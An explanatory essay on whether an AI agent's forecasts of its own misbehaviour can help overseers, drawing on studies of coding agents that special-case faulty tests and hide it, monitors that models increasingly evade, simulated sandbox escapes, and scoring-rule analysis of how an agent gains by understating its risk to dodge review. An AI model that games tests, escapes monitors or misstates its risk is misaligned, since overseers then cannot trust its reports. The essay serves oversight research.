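# Using an AI system's predictions about itself as inputs to its own oversight

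## What it means for a model to help oversee itself

Overseeing an AI system means checking what it does and stepping in when it does something its developers or users did not intend. Most of the evidence comes from outside the system, such as test results, logs of its actions, or a second model's review of the transcript. If the system is a language model, overseers can also prompt it to predict how it will behave, or how likely it is to do something wrong, and use the answer to decide what to test, review or stop.

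Suppose a coding agent, a language model that edits files and runs commands on its own, has to write a function that passes a set of tests. Before it starts, the overseer asks the agent how likely it is to tamper with those tests. Company rules require a human to review any run where the answer is above 20%. The agent answers 5%, so nobody reads the run, and the code ships once the tests pass. Whether this arrangement is sensible depends on how reliable the agent's estimate is.

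The worry behind the question is realistic. The ImpossibleBench benchmark gives agents tasks whose tests contradict the specification or each other, so an agent can pass only by cheating. *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) ran three Anthropic models on such tasks. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 39 of 180, Opus 5.5 passed 5 of 180 and Haiku 5.5 passed 2 of 120. In every case, the agent cheated by writing a special case into its own code so that the function returned the wrong answer the faulty test expected. No agent left an edited test file. *EPISTEME* (2026), which describes a system for checking what coding agents do with their tools, calls this exploiting a test, as opposed to tampering with it. The wording of the question therefore matters, because a Claude model that put its chance of tampering at zero would have been right about every one of these runs, and the reviewer would have missed all the cheating.

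The timing of the question also matters. In 16 of the 55 cheats that Ghosh recorded in the main study of these three models, reading the test file was enough to lead the agent to put the special case into its first version of the code, before it had run any test. A forecast made before the agent opens that file cannot take the contradiction into account, though it may still reflect how the agent tends to handle contradictions. Asking for a forecast may also change the agent's behaviour. When Ghosh added a sentence announcing that an AI reviewer would read the transcript, Sonnet's cheats on the same 60 tasks fell from 22 to 8, and an agent asked about tampering would probably also suspect that its work will be checked.

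### Forecasts, reports and confidence

The agent's 5% is a self-forecast, a statement made in advance about what the model will do or how likely it is to do it. A self-report is made afterwards and describes what the model did or why. Stated confidence is the probability a model gives that its answer is correct or that it will succeed at a task.

An agent's confidence that it will succeed differs from a forecast of its own conduct because it covers only the result. An agent that is 90% sure its code will pass the tests may expect to solve the task, or it may be about to special-case the tests. On ImpossibleBench, no honest solution passes the tests, so an accurate 90% confidence in passing would amount to a 90% forecast of cheating.

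Evidence about self-reports is mixed. When Ghosh asked for a final report after each run, the reports from all 55 cheating runs named the special case. Without the request, Sonnet and Opus mentioned it in none of 52 cheating runs. In tests of hacking skill by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, every model checked tried to cheat, at rates from 7.8% of 475 runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that the models did not consistently acknowledge the attempts when asked and described them as wrong less than half the time. The results may differ partly because Ghosh counted whether a model named the act, while AISI also looked at whether the model judged it wrong. Neither result carries over to self-forecasts,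 because a model writing a self-report can reread the transcript, which doesn't exist before the run.

### Where a self-forecast can enter

Developers can use a model's self-forecasts to choose what to test before release. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of examples, can leave a model with behaviour that appears only under rare conditions. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (Kutsyk and Zieliński, 2026) describes a recipe assistant that adds a poisonous ingredient only when the request involves fish or seafood. A tester who never asks about either will not find this, but would know where to look if the model could describe the tendency. Without extra training, models tend to answer questions about their own behaviour with stock claims to be helpful and harmless. Kutsyk and Zieliński therefore trained a small add-on that helps the model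 report the behaviour, and its answers then gave some indication of all seven hidden behaviours they tried. An earlier method missed some of them entirely, and in those cases it named wrong behaviours more than 95% of the time. A wrong lead mostly wastes tests, and the greater danger is that developers skip a test because the model reported no problems.

At the start of a task, an overseer can use a self-forecast to decide how closely to watch the model, as in the coding example. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) describes monitoring that triggers automated safeguards or human review when it detects something concerning. A forecast would let the overseer commit those resources earlier, by assigning a reviewer, choosing a stronger monitor or withholding some permissions. An error does more harm here than in test selection, because a forecast that is too low reduces scrutiny of a live run.

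An agent can also stop and ask just before a particular action, such as deleting a database, if it estimates that the risk exceeds some limit. By then it has seen the files and knows the exact command, so it has much more information than it had at the start. *EPISTEME* describes a similar arrangement, in which agents declare the purpose of a tool call and the system can compare that declaration with the call's effects. A misbehaving agent can declare its purpose honestly, give a purpose that the effects contradict, or give a false but plausible one that fits them. The last is hard to detect because the comparison shows no mismatch, and a misbehaving agent could likewise give a false but plausible forecast of risk.

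### Why overseers want this information

Tests cover few of the situations a deployed model will encounter. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) points out that the gap is widest for long interactions with tools or several parties, which take a lot of resources to construct and are hard to measure faithfully. Asking the model what it would do takes almost no resources. Tests are also less useful when a model can tell it is being tested. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which draws on 25 expert interviews from earlier in 2026, lists this among the pressures already visible.

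Once a system is in use, overseers rely on monitors, which are people, programs or other models that check its work for unwanted behaviour. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes the typical set-up, in which one frontier model reviews another's actions and its chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts. The technical report behind that post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2 December 2026), suggests that this kind of monitoring is becoming less dependable. In AISI's tests of unreleased models, the team found that many of the properties monitoring depends on were weakening, some faster than they had expected.

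*AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news summary from 凤凰网科技, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without writing out any working. The problems would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the previous best. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when researchers told them to, but they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figure for how often models do this in ordinary use.

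AISI also had models try to break out of simulated sandboxes, which are closed environments that limit what a program can reach, while a monitor saw only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without triggering an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped undetected in roughly 16% of all runs. This was a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and the monitor caught nearly every escape that required the most complicated steps. AISI still considers monitoring useful, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) supports this view, reporting that improvements in base models go with better unwritten reasoning and that reinforcement learning can give models more control over what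 they write.

All this makes another source of information more attractive, but it does not make self-forecasts more reliable, and some of the same changes could make them less reliable. A model that can keep a topic out of its written reasoning can presumably also keep it out of a forecast.

### Measuring a forecast

Suppose that the coding agent gives a forecast before each of 20 runs, and that the overseer later checks every run for tampering.

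| Kind of task | Forecast | Runs | Tampered | Did not tamper |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Routine | 10% | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| Hard | 20% | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Contradictory tests | 60% | 5 | 3 | 2 |

An agent is well calibrated when the probabilities it states match how often the events happen. The agent's calibration is perfect here because it tampered in 10% of the runs where it gave a 10% chance of tampering, and likewise for 20% and 60%. Showing this with real data would take many more runs.

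Correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relation. Across the three kinds of task, the correlation between forecast and measured rate is 1. Across the 20 single runs it is only 0.48, because each run either involves tampering or does not, and a forecast of 60% matches neither outcome. A correlation therefore means little unless the reader knows what it was computed across. Blandfort and Pawar, for instance, correlate predicted rates with measured rates across test conditions.

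The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with tampering counted as 1 and its absence as 0, so lower scores are better. A forecast of 60% scores (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 if the agent tampers and (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36 if it does not. The agent's average over the 20 runs is 0.145. Forecasting 25% every time, based only on the fact that a quarter of all runs involve tampering, would average 0.188, so the agent's knowledge of its tasks modestly improves its forecasts.

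The overseer needs a threshold to act on forecasts. If a person reviews every run with a forecast above 50%, they read the five runs with contradictory tests. Three of these are among the five cases of tampering, a hit rate of 60%, and the other two are among the 15 harmless runs, a false-alarm rate of 13%. Lowering the threshold to 15% raises the hit rate to 80% and the false-alarm rate to 40%.

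AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarises this trade-off over all thresholds. It is the chance that a randomly chosen bad run has a higher forecast than a randomly chosen harmless one, counting ties as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The table contains 5 × 15 = 75 such pairs, and the bad run has the higher forecast in 57.5 of them by this count, which gives an AUROC of 0.77. Ghosh checked whether a streak of failed tests precedes cheating and got an AUROC of 0.517, which is close to guessing.

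Some of these measures can get worse while others stay the same. If the agent halved every forecast, to 5%, 10% and 30%, the correlation and the AUROC would not change, but the Brier score would worsen to 0.171, and at the 50% threshold nobody would review anything. An overseer with enough checked runs could notice that the forecasts were too low and lower the threshold, but one without them would see only reassuringly low forecasts.

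Plain accuracy, the share of correct yes-or-no predictions, is a poor measure of a forecaster when bad behaviour is rare. Opus cheated in 5 of Ghosh's 180 impossible tasks, so a forecaster that always answered "it will not cheat" would have been right 97% of the time, despite a hit rate of zero and an AUROC of 0.5.

When cheating is rare, false alarms also make up a larger share of the flagged runs. Ghosh's best detectors, language models that read the record or the final report, caught all 55 cheats. Two of the three versions also flagged 5 of 202 honest runs, or about 2.5%. At Opus's rate of cheating, 1,000 runs would yield about 28 real cases and 24 false alarms. If one run in 1,000 involved cheating, reviewers would read about 25 honest runs to find it. Calling these flags false alarms takes some judgement, since the honest runs did contain odd behaviour, such as attempts to install software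 from a sandbox with no network.

### Whose behaviour the answer describes

A model can score well at predicting its own behavior without knowing anything about itself in particular. For example, most coding agents probably tamper more when tests contradict each other than on routine work. A model could have learned this from text about AI assistants and used it to predict its own behavior correctly, just as someone who knows the average commute in a city can often guess a stranger's.

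One check is an outside baseline, a prediction of the model's behaviour made without asking that model, for example from how other models behave. In Ghosh's data, none of the three Claude models ever passed a task with two mutually contradictory tests, so the results of any two predict the third's perfectly. But on tasks with a single wrong test, Sonnet cheated 43% of the time, Opus 5.6% and Haiku 3.3%. An estimate of Sonnet's rate based on the other two would have been about 4%. A useful self-forecast would need to capture this difference between Sonnet and the other models.

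A generic question is the same question asked about capable AI systems in general. The overseer asks the model how often a capable coding agent would cheat on this task, then how often "you" would, and compares both answers with the model's record. If the generic answer predicts the record equally well, asking about "you" does not improve the prediction. Blandfort and Pawar found roughly this for models as released.

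Privileged access is the stronger claim that a model has information about itself that an outsider with the same data could not get as easily. If Sonnet had correctly forecast 43%, it would have beaten the estimate from its sibling models, but an outsider with a few dozen of Sonnet's past runs could have reached about the same figure. A fair test has to give the outsider the same material. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) tries to do this by training other models on the data used to train a model to describe itself.

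A model's forecast about itself can be useful for oversight even without privileged access, since a forecast based on general knowledge can still help a reviewer find the right run. But if an outsider with the same data forecasts equally well, the overseer has little reason to ask the model under review.

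## Theory: when a self-forecast would improve monitoring

Reviewers can read only a small share of runs, so a self-forecast is worth collecting if it helps them find more harm in the same number of reviews. An overseer with time to read every run would have little use for forecasts.

Suppose a company's agents complete 10,000 runs in a week and do something harmful in 100 of them. Reviewers can read 500 runs, and we assume for now that they recognise every harmful run they read. If they pick runs at random, they read 5% of the total and find about 5 of the harmful ones.

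Now suppose the agent forecasts its risk before each run, and the overseer flags every run whose forecast exceeds some threshold. With a 60% hit rate and a 4% false-alarm rate, the overseer flags 60 harmful runs and 396 harmless ones. Reviewers can read all 456 and find twelve times as many harmful runs as before. Most flags are still false alarms, but reviewers now find harm in about one run in eight instead of one in a hundred.

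If the agent understates its risk on the harmful runs enough to cut the hit rate to 10%, it flags 406 runs and reviewers find 10 harmful ones. This is still better than random review, as it is whenever the hit rate exceeds the false-alarm rate. The bigger problem is that an overseer who still believes the hit rate is 60% will infer from the 10 finds that there were about 17 harmful runs and that 7 escaped, when in fact 90 did. The overseer couldn't detect the error from the number of flags either, because a week with 17 harmful runs and honest forecasts would produce about 409.

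### When to hand a case to a reviewer

Long before language models, C. K. Chow studied a similar problem in papers of 1957 and 1970 on automatic recognition, which analysed machines that may decline to classify an input. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) states Chow's rule for yes-or-no questions. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and *c* for declining, the machine should answer only when the probability that its answer is correct exceeds 1 − *c*. With *c* = 0.2, it answers "yes" when the probability of "yes" is above 80%, answers "no" when it is below 20%, and declines in between. Probabilities of 88% and 96% lead to the same decision, so the estimate only has to fall on the correct side of the threshold.

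By the same reasoning, an overseer should review a run when the chance of harm, multiplied by the loss from missing it, exceeds the cost of a review. In the example, the chance of harm is 1% without forecasts, about 13% for a flagged run and 0.4% for an unflagged one. If the loss from missing a harmful run equals the cost of 50 reviews, the threshold is 2%, so the overseer should review nothing without forecasts and the 456 flagged runs with them. If the loss equals the cost of 1,000 reviews, the threshold is 0.1% and the overseer should review every run, flagged or not. These forecasts change the best policy only when the loss is between about 8 and 239 times the cost of a review. For a catastrophic harm, they could not justify skipping any run, although the overseer could still use them to decide which runs to review first when there are too few reviewers.

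A fixed number of reviews is closer to what Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, call selective classification, which limits how often the machine may decline to decide instead of penalizing each refusal. If reviewers read the 500 runs with the highest forecasts, an agent that halves every forecast does no damage because the ranking stays the same, but one that lowers forecasts only on harmful runs does a great deal. If reviewers instead read every run above a fixed threshold, both errors matter. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) notes that Chow's analysis assumes the true probabilities are known, and cites later work in which Chow's rule did poorly when the estimates were badly off.

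The reviewer's ability also matters. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) gives the example of a model that is poor at detecting an unpigmented form of melanoma. The model would normally pass such cases to a doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at them, the model should answer despite its uncertainty. Mozannar and Sontag show that if only mistakes count, the model should hand over a case when the expert is at least as likely as the model to be right.

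Human review can miss a lot. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reports that the tax authority adjusts its research audits for violations its examiners fail to detect. For 2014–2016, the adjustment raised estimated under-reporting by individuals from $145 billion to $278 billion a year. If reviewers in the example recognised only half the harmful runs they read, they would find 30 instead of 60. If a forecast directs reviewers to sabotage they cannot recognise, they will use up reviews without finding it.

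Better selection also lets reviewers spend more time on each hard case. *The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (Raghu, Blumer and colleagues, 2019) studied the diagnosis of an eye disease from photographs. The error rate was about 5.5% for doctors, about 4% for an algorithm, and about 3.5% when cases were divided between them. This was partly because the algorithm made no errors on roughly 40% of the images, so several doctors could look at each of the others. Raghu and colleagues ranked cases by the expected human error minus the algorithm's expected error. A self-forecast could estimate the agent's error, but the overseer would also need an estimate of the reviewers' error.

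KnowNo, a system for robots, comes closest to an agent that stops to ask. In *Robots That Ask For Help*, Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) had a language model propose several next steps, such as putting the plastic bowl or the metal bowl in the microwave, and recorded its confidence in each. They did not trust these numbers as probabilities, so they used 400 scenarios with known answers to find how low a cut-off had to be for the right step to pass it at the desired rate, for instance 85% of the time. In a new scenario, the robot keeps every step above the cut-off. It acts if only one step is left and asks a person if there are more.

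KnowNo met its targets while asking for 10–24% less help than the methods Ren and colleagues compared it with. With GPT-3.5, whose answers were biased towards particular option letters, it still met them but asked for help more often. Poor confidence scores therefore take up more human time but do not lower the success rate. This guarantee holds only if new scenarios resemble the 400 labelled ones and people answer faithfully. An agent that forecast honestly during calibration but understated its risk in use would break the guarantee. KnowNo also measures uncertainty about what the user wants, which is easier to label than whether an agent will misbehave. Gondil (2026), in *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, tested routing based on models' stated confidence about their own conduct. It worked for a well-calibrated model but failed for a poorly calibrated one.

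### What a self-forecast adds to other signals

Most overseers already have a monitor, so they need to know what a self-forecast would catch that the monitor would miss. Suppose the monitor is a second model that reads each finished run and has the same 60% hit rate and 4% false-alarm rate as the self-forecast. If the two err independently, both miss 40% × 40% = 16% of harmful runs, so reviewers can find 84 of 100 harmful runs. If both miss the same runs, 40 still escape and the self-forecast finds nothing new.

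If their errors are independent, the monitor and the self-forecast together flag 860 runs, 776 of them harmless, which is well over the limit of 500 reviews. Reviewers could start with the 52 runs that both flagged, of which 36 are harmful, and spend the other 448 reviews on runs with a single flag. They would find about 63 harmful runs, only three more than with the monitor alone. With enough reviews to cover all 860 runs, instead of the 456 flagged by the monitor alone, they would find 24 more harmful runs. That is one for every 17 extra reviews, far better than the one in 239 that random checks of unflagged runs would find.

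*What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) points out that a combined hit rate means little without its false-alarm rate, since an auditor can reach any hit rate by flagging more. The paper's auditor caught 30% of the bad cases and flagged 16% of the good ones. At the rate of harm in the example, it would raise 1,614 flags, and reviewing 500 of them would find about nine harmful runs.

Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, define the marginal value of a signal as how much it reduces expected loss when added to what the decision-maker already knows. This marginal value can be larger or smaller than the signal's value on its own. In their example, a disease affects one person in 1,000, and a doctor and an AI system each detect 70% of cases and raise false alarms on 1% of healthy people. One positive result implies only a 6.5% chance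 of disease, but two independent positive results imply an 83.1% chance, which is enough to justify treatment that neither result could justify alone.

For the agents, one flag means a 13% chance of harm and two independent flags mean a 69% chance, which could support a drastic step such as halting the run. But if the monitor and the agent always flag the same runs, two flags still mean a 13% chance. An overseer who wrongly assumes independence will then halt many harmless runs. They will also trust unflagged runs too much, estimating their risk at under 0.2% when it is 0.4%. Amin and colleagues show that treating overlapping signals as independent can leave a person worse off than having no AI signal at all.

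Models' errors are likely to overlap. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models shared more errors, even when different companies had built them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also finds that errors become more alike as models improve. Asking more models may therefore help little. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time.

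*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared three models' forecasts on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters' errors. If the misses in the example were that correlated, the self-forecast would catch five or six harmful runs that the monitor missed, instead of 24, and about 34 would escape both. These figures are only illustrative, since errors about world events may overlap more or less than failures to spot misconduct. Choosing monitors that disagree does not reliably fix the problem. *Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity* (Jha, 2026) tested 24 code monitors and found that low agreement within a pair hardly predicted how much the pair improved on its better member.

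The value of a self-forecast depends on the information it adds, and its overall hit rate can be a poor guide to that. Out of 100 harmful runs, a forecast that flags only 10 adds ten detections if the monitor misses all of them, while one that flags 60 adds none if the monitor catches the same 60. A monitor that reads the transcript already has that evidence, so a self-forecast has to draw on something else or use the same evidence better. It can also help by coming earlier, when the overseer can still prevent the harm.

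Overseers can estimate this added value from records. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, fit one statistical model that predicts the outcome from the existing decisions alone and another that also uses the new signal, then compare how good the resulting choices would be. An overseer could do the same by predicting harm from the monitor's scores with and without the self-forecasts. A negligible difference would mean that the forecasts are uninformative or that the monitor already captures their information. The comparison needs outcomes for unflagged runs as well as flagged ones, and those are hard to get.

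### The cost of checking the forecasts

The overseer in the example cannot learn the hit rate by reviewing flagged runs, however many there are. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) proves this for any filter that selects items for inspection. Without sampling the items the filter left out, nobody can put a useful limit on what it missed.

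The self-forecasts alone have a 60% hit rate, which leaves 40 harmful runs among the 9,544 unflagged ones. Finding ten of them takes about 2,400 random audits, nearly five times the weekly budget. Even ten finds would be consistent with anywhere from about 20 to 70 harmful runs among the unflagged ones, and so with a hit rate between roughly 45% and 75%.

Lawyers who use software to search large document collections face the same difficulty. They call the share of unreviewed documents that are relevant "elusion". *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes an "odd fixation" in the field on samples of 2,399 documents, enough to estimate elusion to within two percentage points. That margin is useless when the true figure is 0.4%. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) warns that even 2,400 documents give only a coarse estimate of the share of relevant documents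 found, which may reveal a major failure but cannot guarantee success.

Small percentages can also mislead because the missed runs are 0.4% of all runs but 40% of the harmful ones. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari describe almost the same case, in which 1% of items are relevant and auditing shows that the filter missed no more than 0.5% of the total, which guarantees only that it found at least half of the relevant items. They also show that the number of unflagged items that must be audited to rule out *m* or more misses is proportional to the size of the unflagged pool divided by *m*. For the agents, 95% confidence that fewer than ten harmful runs remain would require auditing about 2,500 unflagged runs and finding no harmful ones.

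Detecting a collapse in the hit rate takes fewer reviews than measuring the rate. After reading 406 flagged runs in the week of understated forecasts, reviewers have 94 reviews left. If they use these on random unflagged runs, they have a 41% chance of finding nothing, so one week's results are weak evidence. Over ten such weeks they would expect about nine finds, compared with about two if the forecasts had kept their 60% hit rate.

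Tax authorities do this kind of checking on a large scale. GAO's *Tax Administration* (2003) describes a programme in which auditors examined about 47,000 randomly selected returns to measure compliance, because the last detailed study was from the late 1980s.

*Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that audits every decision whose confidence score is below a threshold and randomly spot-checks the rest with a small fixed probability. The score can be the model's own stated confidence. When a spot check finds an error, the threshold rises sharply, so more decisions get a full audit. When a routine audit finds an error, the threshold falls slightly. Over time, this keeps the share of errors that go unaudited close to a chosen target, even if the scores are badly calibrated or someone picks them adversarially in response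 to earlier audits.

The guarantee is weak when errors are rare. With 100 harmful runs and a 5% spot-check rate, the proven bound allows the escaped share to differ from the target by more than 20 percentage points. Spot-checking the 9,544 unflagged runs at that rate would also take about 477 of the 500 reviews. Gibbs and colleagues acknowledge the problem and offer variants that control a different measure of error.

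### Adding scrutiny and removing it

An overseer can use a self-forecast to add to the reviews the monitor triggers, or to cancel some of them. The table compares these two uses, assuming that the monitor and the agent err independently and that reviewers can read every run selected for review.

| Rule | Reviews, 60% hit rate | Harmful runs found | Reviews, 10% hit rate | Harmful runs found |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
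| Review what the monitor flags | 456 | 60 | 456 | 60 |
| Also review what the agent flags | 860 | 84 | 840 | 64 |
| Skip monitor-flagged runs the agent rates as safe | 52 | 36 | 22 | 6 |

When forecasts can only add reviews, a dishonest or useless forecast wastes reviewers' time, but they still find the 60 harmful runs that the monitor catches. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari make the general point that adding a detector to a union of detectors can only reduce what the union misses, though it requires more review. When forecasts can cancel reviews, an agent that rates every harmful run as safe reduces the finds to zero. Even with honest forecasts, cancelling saves 404 reviews but loses 24 finds. Using the saved reviews on randomly chosen runs that the monitor did not flag would recover about two finds.

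The two uses also differ in how easily the overseer notices a mistake. When the agent raises a false alarm, a reviewer checks and sees that nothing was wrong, but a false assurance leads to no review, so nobody learns of it without a random audit. This difference matters most if the agent has a reason to understate its risk.

The case for adding scrutiny assumes that reviewers can take on more runs. If they can still review only 500 and pick at random from all 860 flagged runs, they find about 49 harmful ones, fewer than with the monitor alone, because runs flagged by the agent take the place of some flagged by the monitor. A similar loss is harder to notice when an overseer replaces random review with review based on self-forecasts. Every unflagged run loses its 5% chance of review, and if the agent flags only harmless runs, reviewers find about one harmful run instead of five.

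False alarms disrupt users' work as well as taking reviewers' time. In the example, a stop-and-ask rule interrupts legitimate work 396 times to catch 60 harmful runs, and users who get many unnecessary requests may start approving them without reading them. An agent could also flag too many runs for reviewers to handle, out of excessive caution or on purpose. If its false-alarm rate rises from 4% to 20%, it flags 2,040 runs, and reviewing 500 of them at random finds about 15 harmful ones. If it flags every run, reviewers are again choosing from all runs at random.

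Reserving review capacity for the monitor limits the damage. Reviewers first read the monitor's 456 flagged runs, then give the remaining 44 reviews to runs that only the agent flagged. Honest forecasts then bring the total to about 63, and neither flooding nor understatement can push it below 60. However, this leaves good forecasts little room to help, so an overseer who finds them informative in random audits would want to increase the forecasts' share of reviews, ideally by adding reviewers. The random audits also need reserved capacity, since they are the only way to find out whether the forecasts have become worse.

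## Theory: what a model gains by misstating its risk

An agent that forecasts a low risk attracts fewer reviews. If a review leaves the agent worse off, for example because reviewers withdraw permissions or give a lower reward in training, the agent benefits from understating its risk. Overseers can reward accuracy to counter this. But the usual rewards for accuracy assume that the forecaster has no stake in how people use the forecast and no influence on the outcome, and an agent forecasting its own conduct may have both.

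### Rewarding accuracy

A proper scoring rule is a reward under which a forecaster does best on average by stating its true belief. The rule is strictly proper if every other statement does worse. The Brier score, used as a penalty, is strictly proper. If the true chance that the agent will tamper with its tests is *q* and the chance it states is *p*, the average penalty is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

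The agent's statement affects only the first term, which is zero when *p* = *q*. The second term is the expected penalty that even an honest forecaster receives because the outcome is uncertain. It is largest when *q* is 50% and is zero when *q* is 0% or 100%.

Some reasonable-looking rewards are not proper. If the penalty were the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, an agent with a 30% risk would receive an average penalty of 0.42 for saying 30% and only 0.30 for saying 0%. Another strictly proper rule scores a forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, point out that language models train on the negative of this score when they learn to predict text.

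Most work on scoring rules assumes that the forecast does not affect the event. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) quotes a 1956 paper by McCarthy that explicitly assumes neither the forecaster nor the person asking can influence what happens.

### A cost for scrutiny

Suppose first that the forecast does not change the agent's conduct, but that scrutiny costs the agent *c* times the risk it states. Its average penalty is now

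(*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*) + *cp*.

The slope of this expression in *p* is 2(*p* − *q*) + *c*, which is zero at *p* = *q* − *c*/2. With a true risk of 0.30 and *c* = 0.20, the agent does best by stating 0.20. Its average penalty is then 0.26, compared with 0.27 for the honest answer.

The gain is small, but the model benefits from some understatement however small *c* is, because the Brier penalty squares the error. Lowering the forecast one percentage point below the model's actual estimate raises the expected Brier penalty by 0.0001 and reduces the loss from scrutiny by 0.002. Giving accuracy more weight shrinks the understatement but doesn't remove it.

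An overseer who knew *c* could add *c*/2 back to each forecast, but this fails for risks below *c*/2 because a forecast cannot go below zero. With *c* = 0.20, an agent forecasts 0% whether its true risk is 1% or 9%. In a company where 1% of runs do harm, most runs probably carry a risk below 10%, so most forecasts would be zero and would not help reviewers choose between those runs.

A fixed threshold produces a different pattern. Suppose the overseer reviews every run with a forecast above 20%, and a review lowers the agent's score by 0.04. An agent with a true risk of 30% can avoid review by saying 20%, which lowers its score by only 0.01 for lost accuracy. The agent gains by saying 20% whenever its true risk is between 20% and 40%. The overseer would then see many forecasts of exactly 20% in the records and few just above it, which would be a warning sign.

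### When the forecast changes the outcome

Scrutiny may also deter misconduct. Suppose each extra point of stated risk brings enough monitoring to cut the true risk by half a point, so that *q*(*p*) = 0.3 − 0.5*p*, and leave out the cost of scrutiny for now. The only forecast that comes true is 20%, because 0.3 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.2. Substituting *q*(*p*) into the Brier penalty gives

(1.5*p* − 0.3)² + (0.3 − 0.5*p*)(0.7 + 0.5*p*) = 2*p*² − 1.1*p* + 0.3.

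The average penalty is lowest when the agent forecasts *p* = 1.1/4 = 0.275. It then tampers 16.25% of the time, and its average penalty is 0.149, compared with 0.160 for the self-consistent forecast of 20%. Going above 20% makes the forecast less accurate, but it also increases monitoring, which reduces tampering, and rarer events are easier to predict.

The overstated forecast leads to less tampering than an accurate one would, but it gives the overseer a risk estimate that is 11 points too high. If the model also loses something by being reviewed, it has a reason to state a lower risk. When that loss is *c* = 0.30, the two distortions cancel and the model does best by stating exactly 20%, which is accurate. The overseer would see an accurate forecaster, but the forecasts would become inaccurate if the loss from a review changed.

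*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies this problem for predictive models in general. In its example, a bank predicts a high risk of default and therefore charges the borrower more interest, which makes default more likely. The paper calls a model performatively stable if it is the best predictor of the outcomes that its own use produces, so that retraining on those outcomes would not change it. It calls a model performatively optimal if it has the lowest error when its influence on the outcomes is also taken into account. In the agent's case, the stable forecast is 20% and the optimal forecast is 27.5%.

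*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a loop in which developers optimise a model and its use then changes the data. If developers start with an agent that forecasts a 30% tampering rate, it tampers in 15% of runs. They retrain it to forecast 15%, and the rate rises to 22.5%. The next two rounds give rates of 18.75% and about 20.6%, and the forecasts settle at 20%. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if outcomes respond weakly enough to the model. In this example, a one-point change in the forecast must change the tampering rate by less than one point.

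Stronger responses by the overseer can make any single forecast wrong. Suppose the agent tampers in 30% of unreviewed runs and 5% of reviewed ones, and the overseer reviews any run with a forecast above 20%. A forecast of 30% triggers a review, which lowers the risk to 5%, but a forecast of 5% avoids the review and leaves the risk at 30%. An accurate forecast needs two numbers, the risk with review and the risk without it.

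*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) gives a medical version in which the incentive does harm. A hospital gives extra care to patients whose predicted chance of death exceeds 70%. One type of patient has a 90% chance of dying without this care and a 20% chance with it. The best-scoring forecast is exactly 70%, which withholds the care, because that forecast scores better against a 90% risk than a forecast just above 70% does against a 20% risk. In the agent's case, the best-scoring forecast is just over 20%, which triggers the review and reduces tampering. Proper scoring rules favour predictable outcomes, whether or not overseers want them.

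Oesterheld and colleagues show that changing the scoring rule does not solve the problem in general. For any strictly proper rule, they construct cases in which only one forecast is self-consistent, meaning it would come true if made, but another scores better. Under fairly mild assumptions about how forecasts influence outcomes, the best-scoring forecast is almost never self-consistent. For the Brier score and a yes-or-no event, they also prove that the error is at most the strength of the influence times the forecast's distance from 50%. In the deterrence example, this bound is 0.5 × 22.5 = 11.25 points, which equals the actual error.

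If overseers know a limit on the influence, they can design a scoring rule for yes-or-no forecasts that keeps the error as small as they like. But the rule will penalize the same error unevenly, possibly exponentially more near one probability than near another. When overseers want separate probabilities for three or more outcomes, such as honest work, special-casing and tampering, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

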